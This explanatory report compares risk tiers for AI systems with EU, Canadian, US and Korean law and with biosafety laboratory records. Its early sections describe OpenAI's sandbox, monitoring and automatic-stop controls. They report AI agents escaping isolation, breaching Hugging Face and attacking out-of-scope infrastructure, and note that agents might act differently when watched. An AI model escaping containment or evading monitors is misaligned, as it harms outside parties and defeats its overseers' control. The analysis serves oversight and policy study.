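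Two preliminary results suggest that ordinary customers were using GPT-5.6 Sol under closer supervision than OpenAI's researchers gave to what the company called "an even more capable" model. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its public coding product on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In another experiment, attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure were more than 100 times less common with the product's usual software and instructions.

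A developer may have to switch off blocking classifiers to test a model's capabilities, but this doesn't justify turning off monitoring. A monitor that blocks nothing and only alerts a person when an agent leaves its environment should have little effect on the score.

### OpenAI's three-stage scheme

On 18 November, OpenAI published an arrangement with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. There is a safety review before each move between stages. The stages work as tiers based on where a model runs and who uses it, so the restrictions on a model can change from one month to the next.

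During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. In October it announced that frontier models would lose internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its November scheme surrounds each model with three barriers: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers, and it monitors all use of frontier models.

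If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically. A central system called Control Room can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research workloads stop too. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which arises because the system temporarily stores permission to run.

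In the next stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. It also applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and watches especially for models sending confidential data outside the company.

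External deployment adds more safety tests and, for the most capable models, outside testers. OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts after the fact, which lets it combine evidence from several accounts. The company promises to investigate any safeguard failure, at any stage, even if no harm resulted. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company still chooses what to publish, but a team that notices something odd can now report it beyond its own managers.

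#### Would it have stopped the July breach?

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had ample time to end the evaluation.

This was the company's own test, and it used an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that hindsight had helped it make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the replayed system benefited from that work, the test shows how well it detects a familiar attack, and it might take longer to notice a new kind of escape. Recorded agents also cannot respond to the monitor, whereas live agents might change their behaviour if they knew they were being monitored.

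The September incident is better evidence because the 15-minute alert came during a live run and concerned a different weakness. But it is only one case, and the agent appears to have made no serious effort to hide.

An early alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and left the evaluation running. In September, almost all of the delay came after a person started reviewing the alert. According to Axios, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend-long attack. At that average pace, agents could take three or four more actions in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs, but nearly 900 in the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop the September run. The automatic stop should therefore save more time than a faster manual one, if the monitor recognises the escape.

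### Why the cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often isolation failed and how often it could have failed, and these reports do not reliably give either number. METR comes closest. It reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them joined the message board, which would be 6% of 20,000 agents or 1.3% of 90,000.

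Even the exact percentage would be misleading, because the agents didn't escape independently. One agent's discovery helped hundreds of others. We could count the breach as 1,200 failures by agents or as one failure of a shared service. The second count is more useful to someone designing a sandbox, but a single failure is very little evidence of how often such failures will happen.

As with misused accounts, the public cases give only a minimum count. Some escapes may go unnoticed, and a company may decide not to publish those it notices. OpenAI found several of its earlier incidents only when it reviewed old records after the breach. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, though some may not have involved a failure of isolation.

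METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Estimating a failure rate would also require records of how many runs took place, what each run could access, and how closely people monitored it.

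## Audits and studies of risk tiers set by law

Governments have also written risk tiers into law, mostly to cover ordinary systems such as programs that rank job applicants, assess benefit claims or control machinery. A company can't amend these tiers as it can those in its own framework, but in most of these schemes the company or agency using a system still makes the first decision about its tier.

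### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines risk tiers in advance and sorts systems into them mainly by intended use. However, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the criteria are often abstract, which leaves part of the assessment to the provider, which builds or sells the system, or to the deployer, which uses it.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
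|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation | Do not sell or use | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk | Hiring tools, safety components of machines | Risk management, good data, logs, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency only | Chatbots, synthetic images | Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
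| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | None specific to the tier | n/a | n/a |

Large companies face whichever maximum is higher, and small and medium-sized ones whichever is lower.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure.

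Article 6(3) offers a way out of the second route. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even though Annex III lists the use, if the system poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- finding patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- preparing material for a later assessment

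A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. To claim it for any other system, the provider writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database, and can then put it on sale without anyone's approval.

In 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration step. The EU's data protection authorities objected, in an opinion published on dataprotection.ro, that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption improperly. The final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the article requiring registration unchanged.

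The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also narrowed the term "safety component". AI used only for things like convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The hospital's coding agent would still be hard to classify. Annex III does not list ordinary hospital record-keeping. But if the program that transfers lab results counted as a medical device, someone would have to decide whether an agent that edits its code is a safety component. The agent's purpose is efficiency, which suggests it isn't one, but a wrong dosage unit could endanger a patient.

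#### General-purpose models

The Act puts general-purpose models with systemic risk in a separate tier, with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this tier.

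This reverses the arrangement in Article 6(3), where the provider's judgement stands until an authority challenges it. The difference also matters in practice, because only a few companies train models on this scale, while many thousands sell software that might fall under Annex III.

### Tiers in Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which converts the answers into a percentage score. Each quarter of the scale is one impact level, from Level I (minor, easily reversed effects) to Level IV (very serious, irreversible effects). At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

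Promised safeguards can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% from its raw impact score. A system with a raw score of 58% would be at Level III, but the deduction gives

58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

which is Level II, where the software may decide alone. The deduction could therefore remove one safeguard because the department reported having others.

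The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) created a single "high-impact" category for AI used by US federal agencies. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular use is not. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for their high-impact uses. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must track and report the waivers.

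South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI systems as "high-impact" if they could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. A company reviews its own system first, but can ask the science ministry to confirm whether it is high-impact. An unsure company can therefore get an official decision before the product goes on sale, which Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act doesn't offer.

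The American state laws on frontier models use compute. California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

### How often people can tell which tier applies

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested the European categories before the law was final. The German organisation classified 106 systems used in company departments and judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk. It could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how regulators read the text. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement.

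These figures are now mainly of historical interest because appliedAI worked from three competing drafts and its analysis did not cover the exemption in Article 6(3). appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which grew out of the project, warns that its systems are mostly industrial and mostly German.

#### A study of 628 startups

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a much larger study published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, used a language model to collect 2,451 products and uses from the websites of 628 German AI startups. Five language models then voted on the tier of each, and two people reviewed the results. The study gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use.

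Of the 628 startups, 69 (11%) could not be classified. Of the remaining 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. None appeared to sell a prohibited system.

The drop from 40% unclear to 11% doesn't show that the final law is clearer, because the samples differ and one clearly high-risk product settles a startup's tier even if its other products are ambiguous. Most of the doubt came from missing facts about how customers would use a product. For example, software that predicts battery failures might be low-risk in one setting and a safety component in another. A tool that plans work shifts could be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

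The institute concludes that high-risk systems are more common than the Commission expected in 2021, when it estimated 5% to 15%. But the Commission was counting AI applications, and the institute counted startups by their riskiest application. The startups had an average of 3.9 uses each. If a share q of all uses is high-risk, and each use is independent, the share of startups with at least one is about

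1 − (1 − q)^3.9

This equals 25.4% when q is about 7%, which is well within the Commission's range. A startup's products usually resemble one another, so the true figure is probably higher than 7%, but we can't tell from the published percentage whether the Commission was wrong. The researchers also ignored Article 6(3) because there was no official guidance at the time, so some of the startups they counted as high-risk may be able to exempt themselves.

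#### People classifying their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied employees with inside knowledge of their systems. They built an online questionnaire that guides users through the Act's rules and tested it with 78 people at a company with more than 100,000 employees. The researchers watched 11 of them use it, and the other 67 used it alone.

Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them had trouble deciding whether one of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to check their product. In the observed group, users also struggled with the definitions of "AI system" and "safety component". "Safety component" has a different meaning in EU machinery law, so an engineer who knows that law could choose the wrong tier without noticing. Several people also answered the questions on prohibited uses by imagining how someone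 might misuse the system, which leads to over-classification because the Act's test is what the system is for.

Only half of the observed users who answered a later survey felt confident using the tool alone. Most of the larger group found its explanations helpful, but Schnitzer and colleagues did not check whether anyone reached the right answer, so a user who was confident but wrong would count as a success. The participants also worked for a single large company, and they point out that small firms often lack the legal and technical experts such a company could consult.

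### Language models as classifiers

Automatic classification would be cheaper, and several groups have tried it. The startup study gives the most detailed record of the errors. The five models together agreed with the human reviewers on the tier of 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. Nearly all their mistakes were in one direction:

| Reviewers' decision | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency | Models chose low-risk |
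|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models put 197 startups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers moved 55 of them down. Without the review, the study would have reported 35% of startups as high-risk instead of 25%.

The models appear never to have missed a high-risk startup, but this result may be inflated because the reviewers saw the models' label and reasoning before giving their own answer. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, and if the models and reviewers made the same error, it would count as agreement. A fairer test would have the reviewers classify a sample without seeing the models' answers.

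*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports similar overall agreement but the opposite error. A language model and human experts agreed on the tier of 90% of 138 imagined uses of AI. In the 14 disputed cases, the model called the use low-risk, but the experts found too little information to decide. Those cases make up nearly a quarter of the 62 uses in the lower tiers. A regulator would want more information about such uses before they were placed in a lower tier.

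*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write 339 short scenarios to fit the Act's four tiers and another to identify the tier of each. The second model recognised 89% of the prohibited scenarios and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, and it put far too many systems in the transparency tier.

Part of that failure may come from the labels used to score the answers. Davvetas and colleagues based their transparency tier partly on Article 10, which sets data rules for high-risk systems, so their boundary differs slightly from the Act's. No legal expert had validated the labels either. The high scores at the top have a similar weakness, because a scenario that a model wrote to break a specific rule is easier to recognise than a real product's marketing page.

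#### Disagreement among experts

These studies treat an expert's answer as correct, but experts also disagree. In *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance specialists rated uses of AI that a language model had classified. They wanted a higher tier for one use because the system might capture a bank card's PIN. Participants also rejected the high-risk label for a system that identifies suspects in video footage, although law enforcement is one of the areas the Act lists. At least some of them seem to have judged how dangerous a use was, while the model was asked what the law covers.

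Researchers often measure such disagreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three types. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. If the three types were equally common, two raters would have agreed about 79% of the time. The four raters agreed least on the type that required the most judgement about AI.

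Those raters classified legal requirements, not products, so 0.69 doesn't estimate how well people agree on a system's tier. In the startup study, two people independently checked every label, but the study reports only their joint decision, so it gives no agreement figure either. Without such a figure, we can't tell how many apparent errors by companies or models are reasonable differences of interpretation.

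### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 in effect divides automated hiring tools into two tiers, those that need a bias audit and those that don't. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to obtain an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

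In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The lack of published audits could mean that most employers were ignoring the law, or that few of them used a tool it covers. The city's rules apply only if the tool's score outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have the final say, publish no audit and give no explanation. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

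The compliance rate depends on the share of employers that the law covers, x. Assuming that only covered employers published audits, it is

18 / (391x)

The compliance rate was 4.6% if the law covered all 391 employers, but 92% if it covered only 5% of them. The actual rate cannot be determined from the study's data, and the students may also have missed reports that were hard to find.

Nearly all the published audits showed selection rates above four-fifths of the most successful group's rate, a rule of thumb used in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a poor result also has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, and its audit would then never appear in the sample.

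According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also lets auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) examined published audits and reported problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the audits covered. They work for an auditing firm that sells software for complying with the law, so they have direct experience of audits but also an interest in demand for better ones.

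### What government records reveal

Many public agencies have to publish lists of their AI systems, which should make them easier to check than private employers, but the lists have the same gap.

In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues compiled a register of roughly 300 AI tools that Canada's federal government had used, tested or planned. Departments had published only about 20 Algorithmic Impact Assessments by then. Many of the tools were not subject to the directive that requires these assessments, for example because they did not help make decisions about people or predated it. The comparison doesn't show how many assessments were missing, since departments did not have to explain publicly why they had not done one.

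The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it examined in December 2023. In July 2025 it reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had roughly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Neither review tested whether agencies had put individual systems in the right category under M-25-21. The first predates the memorandum, and the second mainly concerned generative AI.

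A useful audit of the American scheme would start with the uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not, and check the agencies' written reasons. It would also separate waivers, which leave a system in the higher tier without one of its safeguards, from reclassifications, which remove it from the tier.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, published a survey of potential high-risk systems in December 2025. EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* describes the survey as voluntary and one of the first by an authority that will enforce the AI Act. The EDPS found that institutions "often face difficulties when defining an AI system as high-risk", according to Velatir's *The EDPS report reveals what most organizations already suspect*. Velatir,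 which sells software that tracks employees' use of AI, argues that voluntary surveys miss tools that staff adopt without telling anyone. This argument suits its business, but it is a fair criticism of any inventory that relies on people reporting what they know about.

### Letting the regulated party decide first

A provider, employer or agency that decides the stricter rules don't apply to it usually also avoids the duties that would have produced evidence about that decision. This makes under-classification harder to find than poor compliance by an organization that has accepted the higher tier.

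Regulators have good reasons to let providers classify their own systems first. A provider knows what its system does and which customers use it, while the researchers who relied on startups' websites could not classify 11% of the companies. Self-classification is also fast. An authority that spent one working day on each of 50,000 systems would need about 227 years of staff time, at 220 working days a year. Many of those systems would be spam filters and similar tools that need no attention. Companies would also have to wait for an answer each time they changed a product.

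But knowing the system doesn't remove the incentive to choose the lower tier. Research for the Commission in 2021 estimated that the high-risk duties would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product. Startups in the German study had raised a median total of €1.4 million to €2.4 million, depending on the tier, so compliance for one product could use up a large part of a startup's money.

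The fines may not outweigh that saving. The Act allows a fine when a provider misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so one with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Even if an authority were certain to catch it, the fine would be less than a third of the lowest estimate of compliance costs. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay €30 million, but with a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine would be only €300,000.

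Besides imposing a fine, an authority can order the provider to comply or take the product off the market, and customers such as banks and hospitals may refuse to buy a system with a doubtful classification. Withdrawal could put a startup with one product out of business, but these threats still depend on someone examining the system.

#### Registration and random audits

Registration makes some examinations possible because authorities can choose which systems to check from the EU database instead of first having to find them.

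The database includes providers that accept that their use is in Annex III but claim the exemption from the high-risk tier. Providers that decide their use isn't in Annex III, or that their software isn't AI, don't have to register. If authorities checked only registered exemptions, a provider could avoid attention by relying on one of those other reasons.

A random audit would show how common such errors are. If an authority examined 400 randomly chosen registered exemptions and found that 40 were wrong, it could estimate an error rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 13%. It could not get this figure from complaints alone, because they come from cases where somebody has already noticed a problem. To cover unregistered systems, the authority would need a second sample, for example from companies that sell hiring or credit software.

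Some systems would also need two auditors, each classifying the system without seeing the other's answer or the provider's. If auditors disagreed with each other about 10% of the time, their disagreeing with providers 10% of the time would be weak evidence of cheating.

### Enforcement by late 2026

Most of these rules are too new, or were postponed too recently, for anyone to learn much about classification from their enforcement. No European authority can yet penalise a company for neglecting the high-risk duties, because those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The bans have carried fines since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. South Korea has promised companies at least a year without fines, so fines there won't start until 2027 at the earliest.

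The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office more direct control over some systems. The office now supervises most AI products built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, inspect premises, and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. A national authority that suspects a violation by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

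New York has the longest record, and its enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the hiring law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

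The 17 are potential violations because the auditors could not always tell from outside whether the law covered an employer's tool, a problem Wright and colleagues had described. Even so, two sets of officials looked at the same companies and reached very different results, so the department's single case is poor evidence that employers were complying. Job applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used one.

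Weak checking is common elsewhere too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Such reports could alert an authority to a system in the wrong tier. The assessment measures whether arrangements exist, not whether they work, and it covers frontier AI rather than hiring software.

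## Staffing and funding records from biosafety laboratories and AI bodies

The two reviews of New York employers showed that the results of a check can depend heavily on who does it. Classifying systems, monitoring them and inspecting the organisations that run them take skilled staff and money. Biosafety laboratories have recorded accidents and inspections for much longer than AI companies, and their records give some idea of whether staffing and funding affect how well tiers are kept apart.

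### Infections and escapes since 2000

Biosafety level 3, the second highest of four, is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease. It adds respirators and controlled airflow. Level 4 is for exotic microbes that threaten life and may have no treatment.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 accidental escapes, found by searching journals, accident databases and online reports. The table divides the infections and escapes by risk group, which ranks the microbe itself from 1 (harmless) to 4 (most dangerous).

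| Risk group of the microbe | Share of 309 infections | Share of 16 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Unassigned, or varies by country | 5.2% | 0% |

Few of the infections came from the most dangerous microbes, which is consistent with the upper tiers working. But Blacksell and colleagues point out that strict rules also limit how many people can handle those microbes, so the low share could reflect fewer people at risk, better protection, or both. The escapes show the opposite pattern, perhaps because a laboratory is more likely to report losing anthrax than losing a common strain of salmonella.

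Procedural errors caused 69.3% of the infections, but that category includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and mishandled samples. It would also include a step that an overworked technician skipped because nobody was there to help, so the figure can't be used to separate carelessness from a shortage of staff.

The share of infections due to procedural errors depends heavily on one microbe, *Salmonella* Typhimurium. It caused 154 of the infections, including 109 in a single outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states. Procedural errors accounted for 150 of the 154. Without that microbe, the share drops from 69% (214 of 309) to 41% (64 of 155).

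Some of the escapes are more clearly linked to equipment and buildings. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drains at a British site and reached nearby farms. In 2003, a researcher in Singapore caught SARS from a contaminated sample of another virus. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) lists poor training and record-keeping, a lack of freezers, faulty air filters and broken equipment among the problems at the Singapore laboratory. Better funding could have fixed several of these, though the list doesn't show which mattered most.

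The largest escape came from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The plant used expired disinfectant, and health officials eventually counted 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The expired disinfectant could reflect a tight budget or neglect, and Blacksell and colleagues classify the case as a "procedural error", which could describe either.

### Why accident rates are uncertain

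To calculate how often accidents happen, we would need to know how many people work with dangerous microbes and for how long. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives some rare American figures. Between 2004 and 2010, CDC received 639 reports of possible releases, and 11 of them involved infections. In 2010, 10,639 people had approved access to the most closely regulated microbes and toxins. If that number had been the same in all seven years, the infection rate would be

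11 / (7 × 10,639) = 1.5 per 10,000 workers a year

Because there were only 11 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 2.6. It does not account for unreported infections, and some of the approved workers may rarely have entered a laboratory.

Most countries lack even these figures. Garbuglia and colleagues found estimates of 43, 69 and 110 for the number of level 4 laboratories in the world, and the estimate of 69 includes some still under construction. In 2007, GAO, the congressional audit office, asked 12 US agencies about level 3 and 4 laboratories and found that none was responsible for tracking the total.

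The number of accidents is just as doubtful. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had treated a microbe as harmless without completely killing it. The federal programme responsible for these laboratories knew of 10 of them. Officials could not easily search for such cases because the programme's reporting form had no place to identify them until November 2017.

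*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes earlier lists of accidents as incomplete too, partly because they depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Researchers who later searched the literature up to 2024 found 712 human infections in 250 reports. That is more than twice Blacksell and colleagues' 309, and three extra years are unlikely to explain the difference, so the count probably depends heavily on how people search.

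### Anthrax that moved down a level

A 2014 accident at CDC resembles the problem of separating AI tiers, because material moved from a higher level to a lower one on the basis of a test. According to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, on 5 June a scientist in a level 3 laboratory prepared extracts from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, to try a faster method of identifying them. Staff planned to use equipment in level 2 laboratories, so they had to kill the bacteria first.

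Frieden, in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, described to Congress what happened next. He was CDC's director at the time.

1. Staff left the anthrax samples in acid for 24 hours.
2. They checked for survivors by putting treated material on a plate where live bacteria would grow. This material had been in the acid for only 10 minutes.
3. They saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the samples to the level 2 laboratories.
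4. On 13 June, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff who might have breathed in anthrax. By 30 June it had concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Nobody became ill, and later experiments suggested that 24 hours in acid had probably killed the bacteria. The samples may well have been safe at level 2, but the people who moved them didn't have good evidence of that.

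Frieden named the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists as the main cause. The staff had also used an unapproved method and did not know that published research called for further steps. They had chosen a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have been suitable. There was no standard procedure for killing such microbes and transferring them to other laboratories.

These causes do not include a lack of money. The head of an agency has some reason to mention a tight budget when he speaks to Congress, so the omission is modest evidence that funding was not the main problem. Staffing is harder to rule out, since senior scientists need time to review plans and junior ones need training. The internal review also found problems with CDC's response, including doubts about whether its staff clinic could handle a sudden rise in patients.

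The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. Frieden acknowledged that CDC had corrected individual mistakes over the years without dealing with the wider pattern. After the 2014 accident, he stopped all transfers of biological material out of CDC's level 3 and 4 laboratories until each laboratory had improved its procedures. CDC also planned separate checks by the sender and the receiver, so that a live sample could no longer reach a lower-level laboratory because of a single bad test.

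### Inspectors, training and repairs

CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects the American laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes and toxins. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) records that in August 2017 CDC had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant, and the Department of Agriculture had 11, up from seven in 2015. The programme covered 276 registered laboratories, about 4.5 per inspector post, although one registration can include several laboratories.

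In 2016, CDC took between 4 and 224 working days to finish its inspection reports and missed its 30-day target for about 27% of them. Inspectors' workload was one of the main reasons. One Department of Agriculture security specialist also had to inspect ventilation systems, which were outside his expertise. Some laboratories waited a year or more for approval of major changes, and one lost a research grant as a result.

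These figures are good evidence that a shortage of inspectors slows inspection. GAO reports concerns that late reports may also delay safety repairs, but it did not compare accident rates between laboratories that received their reports on time and those that didn't. The share of late reports was higher in 2015, at 36%. CDC then hired more inspectors, but it also began tracking the delays in 2016, so the extra staff may not explain all of the improvement.

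More inspectors would also have helped little if they had kept doing the same work. Laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and checking that nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert". These checks were meant to prevent theft, but nobody had reported a theft since 2003, and the recent serious incidents had been accidents. The programme did not check whether a laboratory's method of killing microbes worked, because it considered this the laboratory's responsibility. One military laboratory shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years before anyone in the Defense Department noticed.

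Inspection results also have to reach someone who can act on them. In 2016, GAO found that senior officials at five federal departments and eight agencies did not routinely receive the results of laboratory inspections, mostly because no rule required it. Fixing that would cost very little. In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders had a similar problem with the warnings from May.

The evidence on training is mixed. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on their experience. In a survey they describe, 69% of laboratory workers but only about 43% of students correctly answered questions about ventilation. However, in the nine incidents covered by *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), most of the people infected were well educated and had years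 of experience. That may only be because most people who handle these microbes are experienced. Without knowing how many novices did the same work, we can't tell who was at greater risk.

The clearest official finding about funding came in 2009, when GAO concluded that a series of laboratory incidents had revealed a failure to fund ongoing building maintenance, among other problems. GAO had examined a power cut at CDC's new level 4 laboratory and the British foot-and-mouth leak.

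| Subject | What investigators recorded | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Infections, 2000–2021 | Procedural errors in 69.3% of cases | Better training would prevent some accidents |
| Anthrax at CDC, 2014 | Growth on one plate, treated for 10 minutes | The samples treated for 24 hours were probably dead |
| Inspectors, 2016–2017 | Seven of CDC's 51 posts vacant, 27% of its reports late | Late reports may delay safety repairs |
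| Laboratory buildings | Incidents such as leaking drains and a power cut | A lack of maintenance money contributed |

Only the third row has figures for both staffing and performance, and the performance it measures is the speed of paperwork.

### Public bodies that oversee AI

The EU AI Office had 60 employees in 2024 and expected to grow to more than 140, which would be over twice the number of inspector posts in the Select Agent Program. But the AI Office also supports research and helps implement the rest of the AI Act, so only some of its staff can examine models and products. The Omnibus has also given it more systems to supervise.

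National authorities will have to check most other high-risk systems. The study of German startups described earlier found 142 that appeared to sell at least one high-risk product. If Germany had one inspector for every 4.5 of these companies, the American ratio for laboratories, it would need 32 inspectors for them alone. It could need fewer, since an AI product may take less time to examine than a laboratory, or more, since the American programme was struggling at that ratio.

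The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly test models, and computing power can matter as much as the number of staff for this work. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, models generally scored higher when they could use more tokens, so a tester limited to fewer tokens might put a model in too low a tier. This is more direct evidence that resources affect classification than anything in the laboratory records, because the researchers varied the number of tokens and measured the change in scores.

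The extra testing isn't very expensive for a large developer. At the starting price of Claude Mythos 5.2, $40 per million output tokens, an attempt that uses 10 million tokens costs at most $400. A thousand attempts would cost up to $400,000, compared with $40,000 at a limit of 1 million tokens per attempt. The difference would be noticeable in the budget of a public body that tests many models in several areas.

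Anthropic has promised US agencies computing power that could help them find more of a model's abilities, but it makes them partly dependent on the company whose model they are testing. GAO raised a similar concern about the Department of Agriculture's inspectors, who sometimes relied on CDC's experts even when inspecting CDC's own laboratories.

### What companies spend on safety

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. It also doubled its safeguards staff before releasing Claude Fable 5. Both changes were large, but they don't show how many people now work on each model or training run. Doubling could mean going from 10 people to 20 or from 200 to 400. Some of the August work may have little to do with tiers, since reliability engineers also keep a service from crashing.

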